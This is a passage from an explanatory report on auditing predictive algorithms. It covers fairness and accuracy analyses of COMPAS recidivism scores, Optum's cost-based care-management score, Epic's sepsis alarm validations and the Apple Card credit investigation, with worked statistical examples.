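| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%, but the two groups would then differ on another measure. If flagged people in both groups must still have a 60% chance of reoffending, the tool will miss 74% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If it must still catch 60% of those reoffenders, flagged people will have a 78% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 60% chance in the second. The groups can be equal on all three measures only if they reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

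In the Broward data, the measured reoffending rate, p, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting the white rate into the formula for Black defendants, with nothing else changed, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%. Putting the Black rate into the formula for white defendants raises theirs from 23% to 38%. By this arithmetic, the difference in measured reoffending accounts for 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap in false positive rates, and differences in PPV and FNR account for the rest.

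The formula does not settle which measure matters more. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge reading a score needs to know how likely the person scored is to reoffend. The formula also doesn't show that COMPAS is free of bias, because p depends on how the auditor measures reoffending.

### An error in the data

Other researchers used ProPublica's published data for three years before an economist noticed a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept 998 who had been rearrested.

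| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest: Black | 63% | 55% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest: white | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate: Black | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate: white | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: Black | 28.0% | 27.9% |
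| False negative rate: white | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The false negative rates barely changed because the 998 extra people scored much like the other reoffenders.

The correction therefore changed the developer's measure but not ProPublica's main finding. In the corrected data, almost half of all flagged people had no new arrest, compared with 39% before. Northpointe had used the same files in its reply to ProPublica, as had Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who wrote from outside the company, in their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Barenstein points out that neither group noticed the error.

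The difference between the groups on this measure also grew, from 3.8 points (margin of error 3.9) to 6.0 points (margin of error 4.4). So the developer's claim that a flag means the same for both groups looks weaker after the correction. But this doesn't support ProPublica's case, because flagged Black defendants were rearrested more often than flagged white defendants.

### Inferring the role of age

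Error rates describe how well a score predicts, but not how the developer calculates it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula from the raw scores, which COMPAS converts to a 1-to-10 scale.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violent reoffending score, but not the values of its weights. The equation multiplies the defendant's age and age at first arrest by negative weights, then adds weighted scores for history of violence, history of breaking court or supervision conditions, and problems with work and education. If the equation is right, each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount.

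The researchers looked at the lowest raw score at each age. A person whose first arrest is the current one, and who has the lowest possible result on every other part of the score, should have a score that depends only on age. If the data include such a person at most ages, the lowest scores show how the score changes with age. They would fall on a straight line if the formula were linear in age, but they formed a curve.

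An earlier version, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), fitted the curve with straight segments, using about 100 people for each score. The violent score fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22 but by only 0.025 a year after about 48, so a year of age counted about eight times as much for the youngest defendants as for the oldest.

This method does not require knowing every input, but it assumes that the formula adds up separate terms and that nothing except age can lower the score. It also assumes that people with the lowest possible results existed at most ages. The researchers could check this last assumption against criminal records, but not against answers about work, education or drug use, which they did not have.

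For their regression, ProPublica's reporters sorted defendants into three age bands. (The 2018 version describes ProPublica's age term as a straight line, but ProPublica's published results show the bands.) The regression therefore treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, although the fitted age curve for general reoffending puts them about 0.7 points apart. Race was correlated with age in the data, so some of the effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race.

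After subtracting the age curve, the researchers tried to predict the rest of the general score from criminal history, with and without race. In their most accurate model, the typical error was 0.51 points with race and 0.52 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. However, typical error is not very sensitive to an effect of race. If half the defendants had scores 0.2 points higher because of race alone, leaving race out would raise the typical error only from 0.51 to about 0.52. For a defendant in his twenties, 0.2 points is as much as the score changes with three or four years of age.

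Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Auditors therefore cannot conclude from unequal error rates alone that the secret part of COMPAS's formula causes them.

### The developer's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the equation in the guide "a clearly informal description" that left out how the company transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age in the way they had inferred. They also asked how a practitioner was supposed to know that the equation was informal.

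Rudin and colleagues had found only a weak link between COMPAS scores and criminal history, which suggested that the tool might depend heavily on questions about work or poverty. In a more damaging objection, Jackson and Mendoza replied that COMPAS counts earlier arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, so the link may have looked weak partly because of how they had reconstructed the inputs.

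Equivant, the developer of COMPAS, had also objected to descriptions of it as a model with 137 inputs. *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of the 137 questionnaire items measure a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent recidivism score uses at most 26 of them.

### What nobody could identify from the scores

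Outsiders still could not determine how COMPAS weights and combines the questionnaire answers. Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One question is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Without these answers, an auditor can't tell how much poverty raises a score.

The researchers also could not tell whether a strange score came from the formula or from a wrong input. They found people with long or serious criminal records who had the lowest possible score. A clerk may have entered the record wrongly, the software may have miscalculated, or the public record may have belonged to someone else. To find out which, an auditor would need the completed questionnaire and the formula. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole, found a mistake on his COMPAS form but could not show that it had changed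 his score.

Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that every agency using the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. An auditor given this access by an agency could therefore learn much more than ProPublica did. Defendants' lack of this access was at issue in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

The effect of race on the score is hard to determine even in principle. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the Broward data to separate direct effects of race, sex and age on the score from indirect ones. It allows that a defendant's earlier offences may be either a route by which race affects the score, for instance through heavier policing, or a separate factor correlated with race. Because the data don't show which is true, the analysis estimates a range of possible effects instead of one figure.

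### Arrests are not offences

All the error rates so far treat a new arrest as a new offence. But police don't catch everyone who reoffends, and they arrest some people who have done nothing. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) objects to rearrest as a measure because arrests, unlike convictions, have not gone through the scrutiny of a court, and because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups.

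Unequal policing can distort the measures used by both sides in the COMPAS dispute. In this example, two groups of 1,000 people offend equally often, and the tool flags 60% of offenders and 20% of everyone else in each group. Police arrest half the offenders in one group and three-quarters in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them.

| | Lighter policing | Heavier policing |
|---|---|---|
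| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with a new arrest | 200 | 300 |
| False positive rate, by offences | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, by arrests | 30% | 26% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 67% | 67% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 33% | 50% |

An auditor with only arrest records would find reoffending rates of 20% and 30% in two groups that both reoffend at 40%. The auditor would also wrongly conclude that false positive rates and predictive values differ between the groups. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% in Broward County could arise the same way, and a larger sample of arrests would not show how much.

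*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, a January 2026 paper, applies a different check to the same data. It tests whether models of reoffending predict a new arrest any better than they predict things they are not supposed to measure, such as the defendant's race or whether the defendant is under 25. The check accepts new arrests as the legitimate target, which the paper itself calls debatable. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn more generally in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use the Broward data to show off new algorithms without accounting for such complications.

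### Defendants who stayed in custody

People in jail have little opportunity to be arrested for a new offence outside it, so ProPublica subtracted time in custody when it checked whether someone had two years of follow-up. This avoids counting people as not reoffending when they were in custody, but it removes many people who were held for long periods. If judges detain people partly because of their COMPAS scores, the missing outcomes will be concentrated among people with high scores. Barenstein cites a 2018 analysis of the same data by Bo Cowgill, who found that crossing from one score category to the next affected judges' decisions.

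*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) follows 8,690 Broward defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason or the end of the data. Of these, 2,410 had a new arrest. The analysis does not need ProPublica's two-year rule because it uses whatever time each person spent free. It still has no information on people who were never released.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

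Economists have found a way to narrow down what the missing outcomes could be. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 cases before 268 judges in New York City. A rota determines which judge sits on which shift, and most defendants appear shortly after arrest, so which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Judges who work in the same court at similar times therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

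In the invented example below, misconduct means missing a court date or having a new arrest before trial.

| Of 100 defendants | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 90 |
| Released, with misconduct | 15 | 27 |
| Held, outcome unknown | 40 | 10 |
| Misconduct if every held defendant would behave | 15% | 27% |
| Misconduct if no held defendant would behave | 55% | 37% |

The strict judge's records alone show only that the misconduct rate would be between 15% and 55% if every defendant were released. The lenient judge's records narrow that range to between 27% and 37%. The narrower range also applies to the strict judge's defendants, because both judges see similar defendants. An auditor could calculate the exact rate only from the records of a judge who released everyone.

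Arnold and colleagues get a single estimate by extending the trend across judges to full release. In the example, misconduct among released defendants rises from 25% to 30% as the release rate goes from 60% to 90%. A straight line through these points reaches about 32% at full release. Both the range and the estimate require near-random assignment and enough cases, but the estimate also requires the trend to continue beyond the most lenient judges.

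The researchers used these estimates to compare how judges treated Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, after adjusting for court and time. Between equally risky defendants, the gap was 4.2 points by the most conservative estimate.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, had already applied the method to a risk model. They trained their own model on defendants released in New York, without race or sex as inputs, and set it to release 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for equally risky Black defendants. The difference was largest among people who would go on to commit misconduct. Their estimates imply that the model would have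 released about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants, which resembles ProPublica's finding that COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often than Black reoffenders.

An auditor who used only the released defendants would have put the gap 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes made little difference in New York. They could matter more where judges hold a larger share of defendants or follow the scores more closely, and an auditor cannot infer their effect in Broward County from these figures. The method also does not solve the problem of arrests, because its measure of misconduct includes them. In the follow-up paper *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used the same variation between judges to build new models that removed the gap and predicted misconduct more accurately.

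### COMPAS in 2026

COMPAS is still in use, though not always for the purpose that ProPublica examined. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study for a jail in New Mexico, describes how staff use it to assign inmates to minimum, medium or maximum security. Staff may overrule it for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 4.8% of cases. Jackson and Mendoza of Northpointe carried out the previous validation there in 2020.

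Severson analysed 40,170 jail stays between 2021 and 2024, after excluding those that overlapped months without misconduct data or had no valid release date. The outcome was misconduct in jail rather than a new arrest. Of these stays, 14.4% had at least one recorded infraction. Staff complete the COMPAS assessment within 72 hours of admission, so people who leave quickly never get a score and are not in the study.

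In 2020 Rudin and colleagues understood that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. Severson reports that the company has published which variables each risk scale uses, but that the weights are still proprietary.

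## Hospital records: a care-management score and a sepsis alarm

A hospital that buys a prediction tool usually keeps both the patients' scores and their medical records. Researchers who work with the hospital can therefore compare each prediction with what happened to the patient, without seeing the vendor's model. They also have better outcome data than researchers studying COMPAS, who had to treat an arrest as a sign of an offence. Teams at US hospitals have used such records to test both a score used to select patients for extra care and an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

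### Equal scores, unequal illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use models to choose which patients to enrol. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used model at a large academic hospital. The seller is Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review.

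The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

The researchers compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

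To see how this affected places on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would not necessarily reach 46.5%, because the swaps used each patient's actual illnesses, which are not available to any model when it makes a prediction.

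### Cost as a proxy for need

The model predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

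Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, even a perfect prediction of costs would tend to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients.

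The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in data held out from training.

| Target of prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
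| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed much less. A standard accuracy check could easily have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading models, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and the total-cost model looks best on that measure.

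A hospital wants to know which patients would benefit most from the programme, and none of the three targets measures this directly. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which would make the number of chronic conditions a better target than cost, though still a proxy.

The hospital's records also showed what doctors did with the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

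The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

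### The data that revealed the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could see patients' later health and costs. The scores and health records were enough to show the gap in illness. To explain the gap, they also needed to know that the model predicted cost, and to have cost records to check that equally ill patients cost different amounts. They did not need the formula that turned claims into a score.

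An auditor who did not know what the model was trained to predict might have guessed it from the same records, because the scores matched later costs about equally well in both groups but did not do the same for later illness. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that outsiders without a model's training data, prediction target and method can only guess why a disparity arises.

Without real patients' health records, an auditor could not have learned from queries that Black patients were in worse health than others with the same score. The model did not take race as an input, so the auditor could not have used paired queries to test its effect. Queries might have shown that higher past costs raise the score, but this seems reasonable for a model meant to find people who need a lot of care.

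### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic, a company that sells electronic health record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes from the data in a patient's record. Epic developed it from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's internal documents and results it had reported with health systems gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine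 patients*.

Michigan Medicine set the alarm to go off at a score of 6. The published totals imply these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

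A patient can also trigger the alarm repeatedly. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who responded every time a patient's score exceeded 6 would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said that Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it does not depend on the threshold. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

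Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This is compatible with Michigan's findings, because an alarm with a low AUROC could still save lives if it made staff more alert to sepsis, but Michigan's accuracy figures do not measure that effect.

Epic disputed that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs. An auditor working with a hospital may therefore be able to inspect the formula as well as the scores.

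Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that its results differed from Epic's because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. He did not think Epic had made a mistake in its own analysis, but he considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to doctors. His team used US health agencies' criteria, which include signs of inflammation and organ damage.

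### Scores before and after doctors act

A sepsis alarm is most useful when it goes off before a doctor suspects sepsis. Suppose a patient has a score of 4 at 8:00. At 9:00, a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Version 1 of Epic's model counts antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so the score rises to 9. At 10:00, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An auditor who counts every score before 10:00 would record a correct warning, although the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the doctor's suspicion leaks into the prediction.

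Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

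| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The scores in all three rows come from the same model at the same hospital. A vendor could report 0.87 and a critic 0.47 without either miscalculating. The last row is the most relevant to whether the alarm gives doctors new information, and in that row the model did no better than chance.

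Label leakage accounts for only part of the drop. Records also contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. The researchers checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the last two rows, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Less information probably explains much of the drop, and Epic's reliance on doctors' actions explains some of the rest.

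The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. The researchers used each patient's highest score in the period they counted. For a patient with sepsis, this period could end within hours of admission. A patient who never had sepsis or a relevant order could accumulate scores for days, which gave more chances of a high one.

To make this comparison, an auditor needs the time of every score and every order. A table with one score and one outcome per patient, like the table of defendants ProPublica built for COMPAS, would not be enough.

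### Three definitions, one set of scores

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a more flexible model made up of many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The model ran for almost six months in 2024, calculating scores that no clinician saw. The researchers compared the scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three common definitions of sepsis.

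| Definition | Usual purpose | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

One definition of sepsis yielded almost two and a half times as many cases as another. Which definition gives the model the best result depends on the measure. AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but at any given threshold, flagged patients were more likely to have sepsis under Sepsis-3, partly because more cases meet that definition. Under Sepsis-3 with a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of flagged patients had sepsis.

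Results also depend on which patients an auditor includes. In 68% of the visits, the patient left the emergency department without being admitted. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to recognise as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use the alarm mainly on its wards.

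Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate order. Version 2 therefore seems to rely less on doctors' actions than version 1 did, although the two timing studies used different hospitals and definitions.

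Because nobody sees the scores in the silent test, they also cannot affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. In normal use, an alarm might prompt a doctor to order both, which could help the patient qualify as a sepsis case and make the alarm look correct.

### Why one hospital's result may not transfer

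In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in normal use at four US health systems. They analysed 227,091 hospital visits, using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis throughout. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The researchers chose a threshold for each health system that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

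| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran in the background, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. This is stronger evidence of improvement than a comparison with the 2021 result, because both versions were tested on the same patients using the same definition of sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, version 2 still had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90.

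Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. If Emory copied Michigan's threshold, it would catch more cases but have more false alarms.

The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay, because these patients often have several other problems. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large specialist centres, which treat more complex patients. In an earlier study of nine hospitals, version 1 similarly did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

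Laboratory routines also affected the results. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. If these cases count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

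Because doctors could see the alerts, the alarm may have influenced which patients met the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely. However, all four systems had already been using alerts from version 1, so the comparison does not show what the rates would have been without any alarm.

Averages across hospitals hide these differences. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital. But by Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals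 used version 2.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The US health department publishes survey figures on how hospitals evaluate predictive AI, which includes tools for scheduling and billing as well as for medical risks. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used such tools in 2024. The table shows how many of these hospitals tested them.

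| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some tools | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Tested all or most tools | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Did not know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

The share that tested all or most of their tools had risen since 2023, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. These results may be too favourable, because only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey and those that test their tools may have been more willing to answer. The hospitals also described their own practices, and one that compared a vendor's figures with a few dozen patients could give the same answer as one that ran a silent test for six months.

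Large hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to report testing than small or independent ones. A *Health Affairs* study published in January 2025 found a similar divide, with more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins, according to Healthcare Dive. Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test a tool on. If a hospital had 50 sepsis cases in a year and its alarm caught 60% of them, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The hospital may need to pool its records with similar hospitals, since a result from a large academic centre may not apply to its patients.

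## Apple Card and Upstart: audits with the lender's own files

A lender that runs its own model has records of the inputs, decisions and repayments. An outsider can study these records only if the lender is legally required to share them or agrees to. New York's financial regulator used its legal powers to examine the Apple Card, while a law firm examined the online lender Upstart with the company's agreement.

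### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs, the bank, decided who got a card and on what terms. In November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his wife's terms and his own. Within days, the bank looked at both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

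The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises Goldman Sachs's banking arm and enforces state and federal fair-lending law. Its investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and Goldman Sachs and interviewed people who had complained. They obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 people in New York who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of this data and concludes that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

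At the department's request, the bank explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. It cited factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

The department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result. Federal law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months before appealing. The bank dropped this wait after the complaints, and the card's website later described the data used in the bank's credit decisions.

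### What the couples could not show and the files could

Comparing spouses resembled a paired query that changes only the applicant's sex, but their credit files also differed, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of sex.

The couples had also come forward because their results were striking. Suppose 10,000 couples apply to a lender that ignores sex, and in 3% of them one spouse gets at least ten times the other's limit because of a longer credit history. If husbands and wives are equally likely to have the longer history, 150 wives and 150 husbands have reason to complain publicly. Someone who hears only from the wives can't tell this lender from one that penalises women. The bank's files also covered applicants who never complained, and they included the credit data needed to compare similar people.

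Even with the files, the regression was a fairly narrow test. As with mortgages, controlling for credit characteristics can hide the harm from a factor the model weights too heavily, such as the number of accounts in an applicant's own name. To detect this, an auditor would need to check the model's predictions against repayments or look for another model that predicts as well with a smaller gap between groups. The department's report describes neither test, although it says the bank had its own programme for preventing disparate impact.

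The report also omits the approval rates and average limits for women and men, the regression's results and control variables, and the inputs to the bank's model. It doesn't explain how the analysts knew each applicant's sex. With so many applicants, sampling error was probably small, so the main uncertainty is what the analysts controlled for. The data may not include the couple who started the dispute, because New York is not a community property state and they lived in one, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage.

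### Estimating race from surname and address

Outside mortgage lending, auditors usually have to estimate applicants' race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and suppose her neighbourhood is home to five in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that she is Black is 2.0 ÷ (2.0 + 0.6), or 77%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

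An auditor can then assign each person to their most likely group, often only if the probability exceeds a threshold such as 80%. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that this can badly distort the measured gap between groups. In their example, the auditor knows only each applicant's neighbourhood and its racial make-up.

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved |
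|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer neighbourhood | 70 | 49 (70%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |

The true approval gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor who assigns each person to their most likely racial group counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poorer one as B. The estimated approval rates are then 73% for A and 27% for B, a gap of 46 points. The error arises because the neighbourhood predicts both race and approval.

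The auditor could instead count each person in the richer neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B, and each person in the poorer one as 30% A and 70% B. This gives approval rates of 59.2% and 40.8%, a gap of 18.4 points. This weighting gives the right answer if A and B applicants from the same neighbourhood have equal approval rates. In the example, B applicants are approved more often than their A neighbours, so weighting overstates the gap. If a lender favoured A applicants over their B neighbours, which is one of the things an auditor might be looking for, weighting would understate the gap.

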